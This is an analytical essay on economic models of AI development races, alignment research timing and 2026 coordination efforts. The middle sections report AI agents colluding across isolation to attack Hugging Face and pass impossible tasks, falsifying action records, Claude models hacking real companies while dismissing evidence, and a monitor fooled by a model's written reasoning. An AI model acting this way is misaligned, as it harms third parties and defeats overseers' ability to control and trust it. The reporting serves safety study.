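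The model doesn't include safety research, but it is easy to add. Suppose a new method halves the alignment tax, meaning the score that a team gives up for any level of safety. This has the same effect as doubling *μ*, and Armstrong and colleagues found that a larger *μ* lowers the risk in every state of knowledge. For five teams with maximum enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, the risk falls from 80% to 60%. So in this model, a lower alignment tax reduces the risk even though the teams don't coordinate.

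### When safer technology tempts its users

People sometimes use a technology more recklessly when it becomes safer, which is known as risk compensation. Suppose a government deploys a modest AI system with a 5% risk of disaster because a more powerful one has a 30% risk. If research cuts the powerful system's risk to 15%, the government may switch to it and triple the risk of disaster. If research cuts it to 3% instead, switching makes everyone safer.

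Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled a race between two rival states. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. If it waits, it may learn enough to deploy safely, but its rival may win first.

In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, neither state deploys anything unless the follower catches up, and then they deploy weaker versions. Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. Research that lowered the risk per use from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

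Safety research helps more reliably when enmity is high, because the states would use their most dangerous technology anyway. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back a partial safety advance until it is large enough to outweigh the temptation to use that technology. They might also work on making a weaker version safer, so that states choose it over the most dangerous one.

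AI companies fit both cases at different times. When a company would release its best model regardless of the risk, better safety methods reduce the danger. But when a company is holding back over safety concerns, a modest advance in those methods could remove its reason to wait. This could have happened in August 2026, when OpenAI was keeping its largest training run on hold.

The gap between the rivals also affects the risk, though a longer lead is not always safer. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is moderately hostile or not very capable leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. But a very hostile follower that is only a little behind may gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand, and in that case the danger falls if it catches up.

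### Cheaper computing power

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Cheaper computing power lets them devote more to both, but a more powerful system may be harder to make safe.

Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them. Cheaper computing power then raises the risk if a 1% increase in performance reduces safety by more than 1%. For instance, if the reduction is 1.5% and a developer doubles the computing power devoted to each, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16%. If the reduction is 0.5%, the odds rise by 19%.

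Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy for one developer could make the risk arbitrarily small. Its rivals would be unable to compete, so it could spend its cheap computing power on safety. People hope that a careful developer with a long lead would do the same. However, a small subsidy could increase the risk. In many cases, it was better to subsidise the developer that feared a disaster less, because if the more fearful developer got the subsidy, the less fearful one cut corners on safety to keep up.

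They checked these results by computer for selected values but did not prove them in general. They also changed the price of computing power for both purposes at once, so the results don't show what happens when only safety research becomes more productive.

### Gan's model

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled three developers going through a "takeoff period". The period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Five per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

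At each moment the rate of catastrophe, called the hazard, is

*λ* = (*h* + *kv*) × *e*^(−*S*)

The first term, *h*, is the danger of having AI of the current capability. The second, *kv*, is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, which grows with the speed of progress, *v*. The stock of safety knowledge, *S*, grows by 0.086 a month at the baseline, so a year of safety research adds 1.03 and cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64%. Gan interprets the danger as misalignment, so this safety research is close to what other writers call alignment research.

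If *H* is the total hazard over the takeoff period, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Slowing down lowers *H* because developers know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but it also raises *H* because they spend more months exposed to the danger at that level.

At full speed, with half of all computing power going to capability research, the model's takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in roughly the last three months. Even halving the share for capability research lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to 22, because computing power doubles every six months.

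### What a month's delay costs a developer

Gan defines the "value of a month" as how much one more month of delay reduces total hazard. In the model, developers slow down only while this value is above a threshold.

If a common rule makes all three developers slow down together, each keeps the same chance of winning the market, and the only cost is that profits arrive later. Gan puts this cost at 0.25% a month, so the benefit of slowing down must exceed that to be worthwhile.

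In a race, a developer that waits alone also loses ground to its rivals. In the model, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. When all three developers are level, the one that waits loses another 2.5% a month because it is less likely to win, which brings its total loss to 2.75% a month.

The developer also counts only part of the hazard it adds. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three companies. If one of them speeds up, it therefore bears a third of the expected loss, and its rivals bear two thirds. For delay to be worthwhile, the value of a month must be three times the developer's own cost, or about 8.3%. In general, the hurdle in a race is

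*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly cost of later profits, *κ* is how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan uses *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 7.5% and *π* = 0.5.

The racing developers' hurdle is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule, and the outcomes differ accordingly:

| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
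|---|---|---|---|
| Race among three developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race between two developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Race among four or five developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule that reduces the risk to 6% almost stops capability research for years. If governments would tolerate only a year's delay, the best common rule still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

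Gan found that developers would also move at the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer would bear all the hazard its research added. But in practice developers publish late and keep some findings secret, and the model leaves out foreign rivals who could use the published findings.

### How much of a safety gain do developers spend on speed?

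Gan tested what happens when each month of safety research yields more knowledge. The table compares the risk if developers kept their original speed with the risk after they adjust it.

| Yield of safety research | Race, original speed | Race, after developers adjust | Common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times the baseline | 86% | 89% | 7.4% |
| Baseline | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% | 4.9% |
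| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% | 4.3% |
| 2 times | 32% | 44% | 3.5% |

When research improves, developers go faster and lose between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. In the last row, though, they already use 95% of their computing power for capability research, the most the model allows, so they might lose more of the gain if they could speed up further.

Spending more on safety has a similar effect. When Gan raised every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the racing developers also raised their capability share from 50% to 75% by taking computing power away from customers. The risk fell from 75% to 53.6%. The model has diminishing returns, so five times the spending produces less than five times the knowledge. Gan thinks the White House Accord of September 2026, which asks companies for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, could lower the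 risk through safety effort without slowing the race.

Doubling the yield removes 31 percentage points of risk in the race but only about 2 under a common rule, where the risk was less than 6% to begin with. In both cases the risk falls by about 40% of its original level. The claim that safety research is useless without coordination is therefore false in this model. Doubling the yield lowers the risk in the race to 44%, slightly below the 47% under a common rule limited to a year's delay. But 44% is still a terrible risk, so the model supports the milder claim that research alone is not enough.

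Under a common rule, better research mainly allows a faster takeoff. When the yield of research doubles, the best common pace rises, and by Gan's formula the takeoff shortens from 69 months to about 40. The world would get the benefits of advanced AI more than two years sooner, at a slightly lower risk.

Coordination also depends on research. In Gan's model, a speed limit is useful because it gives people time to learn about safety. If they learn nothing, a slower takeoff only means more months of exposure to dangerous AI. Gan found that racing developers would then not slow down at all, and a common rule would not require them to.

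This result is narrower than it may seem. Gan assumes that half of the baseline learning needs no computing power set aside for safety, so some of it may come from experience or theory. Gan also assumes that developers eventually finish the takeoff and that the danger ends there. The model leaves out the option of a permanent halt before the dangerous stage, which might lower the risk without any learning.

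### How far to trust Gan's numbers

The 75% risk in the race is an assumption. Gan took it, along with the 18 months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that three developers would race at that speed. The model therefore provides little evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, but researchers can use it to compare policies once they have assumed a level of risk.

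A common rule has a smaller advantage when the assumed danger is lower. If the full-speed risk is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69. The hurdle in a race falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. When the full-speed risk was below about 12%, Gan could no longer make the model fit three developers racing at the assumed speed.

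Several of the model's simplifications matter when applying it to real companies. Each developer picks one speed for the whole takeoff, so it can't react when a rival slows down. Safety effort is fixed unless Gan changes it for every developer. Developers earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, and they don't consider the loss of life in a catastrophe.

The model's most important omission for international policy is foreign competition. Gan's common rule binds every developer in the model, but they are all in one country. A national law could produce the 6% only if no foreign developer were close behind.

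### Does one developer's restraint spread?

In Gan's model of three developers, if one slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement a common rule would bring. A smaller slowdown achieves a similar fraction. If one developer cuts its capability share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three did so.

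Rivals may not slow down when one developer does. For small changes from an even race, Gan found that they follow a cautious developer only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each company has without it, where *N* is the number of developers. With two developers any prize is enough, but with five it must be worth more than 15 times as much. Gan's baseline is exactly at this threshold, so the rivals ignore a very small cut by one developer, though they respond to a large one.

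Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about restraint in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down as well, which could leave all of them better off. A government project that put safety first could have a similar influence. However, a company that reserves the right to speed up when its rivals do has not made a credible commitment.

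In both models, a crowded race is more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when the same resources are divided among more firms, the firms put less into safety and more into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago News that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if someone else caused it, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. Tan applies similar reasoning to the United States and China in *The Suicide Region*. If both countries expect a catastrophe to ruin them whoever causes it, fear of that outcome gives neither much reason to hold back alone.

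A company that asks for regulation may therefore sincerely want a rule that slows everyone down, even if it goes as fast as it can until the rule exists.

### Restraint without a treaty

In Gan's model, developers can't observe one another and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a constant speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A catastrophe can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. "Pacing" means that the firms advance together exactly as fast as safety does, which carries no risk.

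Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The outcome depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain pacing, and racing is an equilibrium.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, either racing or pacing can last.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last but an all-out race can't.

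In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. Each will pace only if it expects the other to do the same. If both expect this, they don't need an outside authority to punish cheating, because each knows that if it races, the other will too. This somewhat supports the idea that common knowledge of a danger could produce restraint without a treaty, at least between two firms that see the danger alike.

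Faster safety research makes such restraint easier, because a firm that keeps level with safety gives up less growth and so has less to gain by breaking away. Suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 1, and the hazard is a constant 0.45 whenever capability is ahead of safety. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. If it advances at 80% of top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the firms can pace.

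A different kind of safety advance can have the opposite effect. Suppose safety still advances at 80% of top speed, but researchers cut the hazard of running ahead of it from 0.45 to 0.15, which is below the lower cutoff. The firms can then no longer sustain pacing, which carried no risk. They race instead, and although racing is less hazardous than before, the hazard lasts as long as the race does. As in the model of Stafford and colleagues, reducing the danger of reckless behavior can encourage more of it.

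Fudenberg and Koh also found a limit to what faster research can achieve. If the hazard grows in proportion to how far capability is ahead of safety, the race will always continue when the danger is low enough, even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance capability. They also assume that safety progress is free and steady, whereas real developers have to pay for it and may cut that spending when competition gets tougher.

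Pacing also depends on whether companies can see each other's progress. If a company can hide a new model for six months and safety advances at half of top speed, it can secretly gain a lead worth three months of top-speed work. Its rival can start racing when it finds out, but the lead remains. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing therefore lasts only if companies learn of each other's new capabilities soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal models.

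In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, information made the race more dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, so they can't use information to enforce restraint, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's sprint by sprinting too. That threat deters cheating only if firms find out about the sprint in time.

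## Can alignment research finish in the time a race leaves?

An alignment method won't prevent a catastrophe if researchers find it after someone has built the dangerous AI. The value of the research therefore depends partly on how fast AI becomes more capable. If researchers need another four years and developers will build dangerous AI in two, the method will come two years late. It would arrive in time if researchers worked twice as fast or developers took twice as long. A developer in a race is unlikely to slow down alone, so even someone who expects every company to welcome a good method may want a common rule that gives researchers time to find one.

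This argument is strongest if alignment is all or nothing. But in Gan's model, each month of safety research lowers the danger a little, so research that is half finished when the danger arrives still helps.

### How fast is AI improving?

METR tracks a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

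In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time of AI time horizons since 2023 at 131 days, or about sevenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put the pace higher, at tenfold a year, but predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of spending on computing power. The November estimate shows no sign of this slowdown yet.

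If the trend continued from 27 hours, models would take about 22 months to reach tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours). At METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, they would take more than three and a half years.

Some of the uncertainty in these measurements matters little for timing. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace an error of that size shifts the forecast by only about four months.

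A more serious doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. For the same models, and at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. More importantly for Naam's case, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. But four months is a short time to judge a trend, and real work includes some tasks that no model could complete as written, which makes an 80% success rate hard to reach.

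Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Models are easier to train in these fields because computers can check the answers, and Epoch AI warned that progress on other abilities may not have sped up. But hacking and AI research both involve a lot of programming, so two of the abilities that worry people most are among those likely to improve fastest.

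### The state of alignment in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave outside researchers an unusual chance to study misaligned behavior in some of the most capable models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they worked together to get a passing score anyway. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assignment. Some also tried to falsify the records of their actions and succeeded on a small scale.

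OpenAI could prevent an exact repeat by isolating its agents better. However, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The models would still tend to do such things if they found another opening.

In four incidents during hacking exercises, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real companies' systems after being told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. It withdrew that explanation about six weeks later, in an assessment published in September, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. It concluded that the models had explained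 away signs that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly.

The incidents were limited, since each involved a single model working on its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence. But its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it could not find a single root cause. In a simulation of the worst case, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thought that changes in training might explain some of the improvement, since adding more alignment exercises had reduced the biased reasoning in a separate test. It was cautious about how well a simulation predicts real-world behavior.

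So researchers can make measurable progress on a fault once they know about it. They are much less able to find such faults in advance, which developers would need to do if the first serious failure could be a global catastrophe. In the six weeks Anthropic took to correct its first explanation, time horizons would have grown by about 30% at the current pace.

Oversight may be getting harder too. One common safeguard is a second AI that monitors the first one's actions and reads the reasoning it writes as it works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties this relies on are weakening, some faster than they expected in May. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and alignment "is not solved". If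 later models reveal less about how they reach their decisions, researchers will also learn less from each month of studying them.

### How much time would be enough?

MIRI's leaders want a halt long enough for people to enhance human intelligence first. They think slowing down for a year or two would help mainly by giving governments more time to agree on something stricter.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is more optimistic about a short delay. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment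 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of information about how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The other is the Hugging Face attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as the ones in that attack, but more capable, could take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At METR's pace, time horizons would grow threefold to tenfold in that period.

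His three-step plan for pacing would let companies keep training models but make them take enough time to align and safeguard each one, with outside evaluators checking that they do. He also says that under coordinated pacing, developers would keep their commercial advantage and the United States would keep its lead, so the proposal suits a company near the front of the race. His reasoning about the models is easier to check, and Anthropic's incidents support it. Researchers learned about faults in Claude that they could hardly have discovered by studying GPT-4, because GPT-4 could not carry out a hacking exercise lasting ten hours or more.

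Amodei gives no calculation for "a year or two". If developers slowed progress so that time horizons took twice as long to double, the next tenfold increase would take two years instead of one, a delay of roughly the length he describes. Capability data cannot settle whether researchers could use that extra year well enough, which is a judgement about alignment.

### Could AI do the research itself?

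Some people expect AI to speed up alignment research enough to make up for the time lost to a race. In 2023, OpenAI set up a team to build an automated alignment researcher and solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, but it disbanded the team in less than a year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that its AI could now do the work of a "research intern", meaning well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher up to a few days. The company still has the broader goal of building an automated AI researcher, which it aims to do by March 2028, and it points out that such a system could also work on safety and alignment.

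AI would not solve the timing problem by speeding up all research, because capabilities research would speed up too. In the example at the start, developers were 24 months from dangerous AI and researchers were 48 months from an alignment method. The table shows what happens if AI makes some or all of the work ten times faster.

| Work that AI makes ten times faster | Months until dangerous AI | Months to finish alignment research | Share finished in time |
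|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 48 | 50% |
| All of both | 2.4 | 4.8 | 50% |
| 80% of capability work, 50% of alignment work | 6.7 | 26.4 | 25% |
| 50% of capability work, 90% of alignment work | 13.2 | 9.1 | 100% |

Automation helps researchers finish in time only if it speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research. The alignment tasks that AI can't speed up will soon take most of the remaining time, so a few slow tasks can determine whether researchers finish.

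There is good evidence that AI already speeds up research in general. METR examined its effect at Anthropic in October 2026, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, interpreted the result as a roughly twofold speed-up. He concluded that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge the size of the effect.

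AI has also done useful work on alignment. To look for further incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, which was more than people could have read. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. But an earlier, smaller search by AI agents had missed the records that contained the fourth incident. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack also had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents, because their thousand or so transcripts were so long, and they described the agents as often unreliable.

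The most direct evidence against automated alignment research comes from tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which is a large part of alignment work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model to write code by rewarding it whenever the code passes a test. They have no comparable signal for whether a research direction is promising, or whether a test would reveal a dangerous fault in a system that nobody has built yet.

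AI is uneven at capability research too. In November, OpenAI published measurements of agents working on its own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. Even so, a developer can measure whether a new model is faster or scores higher much more easily than whether it will behave well when it has a real chance to do harm. This makes the third row of the table more likely than the fourth, at least for now.

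An AI that does alignment research must already be fairly trustworthy, since it could pass its faults on to its successors or conceal them. Checking can fail. For example, when Anthropic tried a new AI monitor on the records of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed the problem because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. Supporters of automation can reply that the AI researcher needn't be perfectly aligned if people can check its results. That is reasonable for a computer program or a repeatable experiment, but less reassuring for an argument that a superintelligence will be safe, which a person may find as hard to check as to write.

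Companies can partly choose the balance between the two kinds of research. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, so a company could assign most of its AI researchers to alignment. Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments may eventually limit how much capability research can speed up. Alignment work that needs fewer large experiments could then keep speeding up for longer. But a company in a race has reason to use its AI researchers on whatever brings the next model sooner. An agreement that limited this use would change the table more than speeding up both kinds of work equally.

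### The case against slowing down

Nora Belrose, then an interpretability researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. Belrose reasoned that alignment researchers learn by testing ideas on real systems, so restricting them to models no stronger than GPT-4 would make their work more speculative. Belrose also expected computing power and better algorithms to accumulate during the pause. When it ended, developers could jump suddenly to much more capable AI, with little chance to learn from the models in between. Belrose further argued that a pause that did not cover the whole world would move research to countries with looser rules or into secret projects.

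The six-month pause that prompted this debate never happened, so nobody can compare the outcomes with and without it. Later events give good support to Belrose's point about learning from real systems. The behavior METR and Anthropic investigated in 2026 depended on agents that could work for many hours and, in OpenAI's case, on hundreds of agents working together. Amodei now supports slowing down, but he agrees that a pause in 2023 would have come too early to be useful.

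The same point is a weaker objection to slowing down in 2026, because developers that delay their next model can still study their current one, and they haven't finished doing so. Anthropic doesn't know why Mythos 5 reasoned as it did. Belrose was hopeful about alignment partly because researchers can look directly inside a neural network, which they can't do with a human brain. Anthropic looked inside its models, but the results only "weakly suggested" that what Mythos 5 wrote sometimes differed from its internal state. More time with the same model might produce clearer answers.

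Accumulating computing power remains a serious problem for a complete halt. If the total doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, developers will have four times as much after a year. In the worst case, they would then immediately build the model they would have reached by that point without the halt. Researchers would have gained a year to study older models but lost the chance to study the ones developers skipped. Governments could avoid some of this by limiting the size of each new training run after the halt, or by limiting chip production during it. Slowing down without stopping also leaves less computing power unused, although a company that moves it to other models, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra, could presumably move it back just as quickly.

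Belrose's warning about other countries is as strong as it was in 2023, because the leading companies are only months ahead. It is an argument against a pause that binds only some developers, and it applies to a pause that binds all of them only if secret projects undermine that pause.

Delay also harms the people whom AI could have helped in the meantime. Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a year's delay could lead to millions of deaths. That is a strong reason to continue developing AI for someone who thinks the year would achieve little, but someone who thinks the risk of extinction is high and that a year would reduce it substantially will still accept the delay.

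### What does a month of delay buy?

Most of these disagreements are about how much safety researchers gain from each month, and whether they could gain it by studying the models they already have. Gan's "value of a month" measures the first, but Gan had to assume how fast people learn. That speed probably also changes over time, because researchers can find many faults quickly when a new kind of model appears and will find fewer after a few years of studying the same model.

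Suppose that some of the faults that would make a future AI dangerous are already visible in today's models, and that researchers find and fix half of the remaining visible ones every six months. The table shows what share of all the dangerous faults they would fix before anyone trained a stronger model.

| Dangerous faults visible in today's models | Fixed after 1 year | Fixed after 2 years | Fixed with unlimited time |
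|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 68% | 84% | 90% |
| 40% | 30% | 38% | 40% |
| 10% | 8% | 9% | 10% |

A year's delay is very valuable in the first row of the table, but in the last row even an unlimited delay achieves little unless researchers can learn from theory or from somewhat stronger models. Amodei, in effect, moved up the table between 2023 and 2026 as models improved. Belrose's argument implies that the models of 2023 belong near the bottom. Yudkowsky would also put today's models low, but he draws the opposite conclusion because he expects the worst faults to appear only in systems capable of killing everyone, which researchers could not build and study without causing the catastrophe.

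The incidents of 2026 give some evidence about which row is right. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models, and concluded that the incidents did not reveal a new kind of misalignment. This suggests that at least some serious faults give early warning. But Anthropic did not foresee how severe these faults would become. Tests of one agent at a time would also have missed the cooperation between hundreds of OpenAI's agents. In that case, researchers needed different experiments more than a stronger model.

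If stronger models reveal new faults that people can survive, it is best to spread a delay across many small increases in capability, so that researchers can study each model before anyone builds the next. A long halt makes more sense if researchers can still learn most of the important lessons from today's models, or if the next increase could kill everyone.

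## How much coordination is enough?

People who want AI to slow down disagree about who would have to take part. The answer depends mostly on how much time alignment researchers need. The leading companies could perhaps provide a few extra months on their own. A slowdown of a year or two would use up most or all of the United States' lead over China. A ten-year slowdown would require the two countries to act together, and they would need more partners as dangerous AI became cheaper to build.

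The table lists the main arrangements that companies and governments made in 2026, from smallest to largest. Only Anthropic's pledges directly limit the speed of development.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they agreed to | Who checks | Who stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own pledges | One company | Outside evaluators on its premises, and a short wait before a new model helps build the next | METR and other evaluators | Every other developer |
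| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia | Safety controls and audits | Each company's own staff, board and outside auditors | Amazon and all foreign developers |
| US access before release | Developers that cooperate with the US government | Letting officials see top models up to 30 days early | The US government | Most foreign developers |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Outside testers, in some cases | The United States, China, Google and Meta |
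| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Talks about AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Nobody | Every other country |

### What one company can do

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps. Frontier companies would each admit "embedded evaluators", companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He wrote that they need not happen strictly in this order. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

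Embedded evaluators are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun this work. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

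As Fudenberg and Koh suggest, evaluators could help competing companies trust one another, because an evaluator inside a company could notice a sprint before any product appeared. But Anthropic can redact confidential information from METR's public reports, as it did with the assessment of its research speed. METR may disclose that information was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, but rivals can't see the information themselves and must rely on METR's judgement.

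In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low but, unlike Anthropic, thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Admitting evaluators does not slow development, so Anthropic added two measures on 30 November. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It is also delaying its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency extend the period substantially.

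A waiting period works because each generation of AI helps build the next, so the delay recurs with every model. The estimates in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, are the middle values of wide ranges from the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
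|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working on everything else. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Even so, the length of a company's delay to a single training run is a poor guide to how much time safety researchers gain.

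### What rivals have agreed

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of three rival developers endorsed Amodei's September essay the day he published it. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work.

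A company gives up much less by publicly agreeing with calls for restraint than by slowing down. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin described a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both companies were also preparing to go public, and AI stocks fell after the announcements.

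On 29 September, Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
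- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everybody involved and oversees the repairs.

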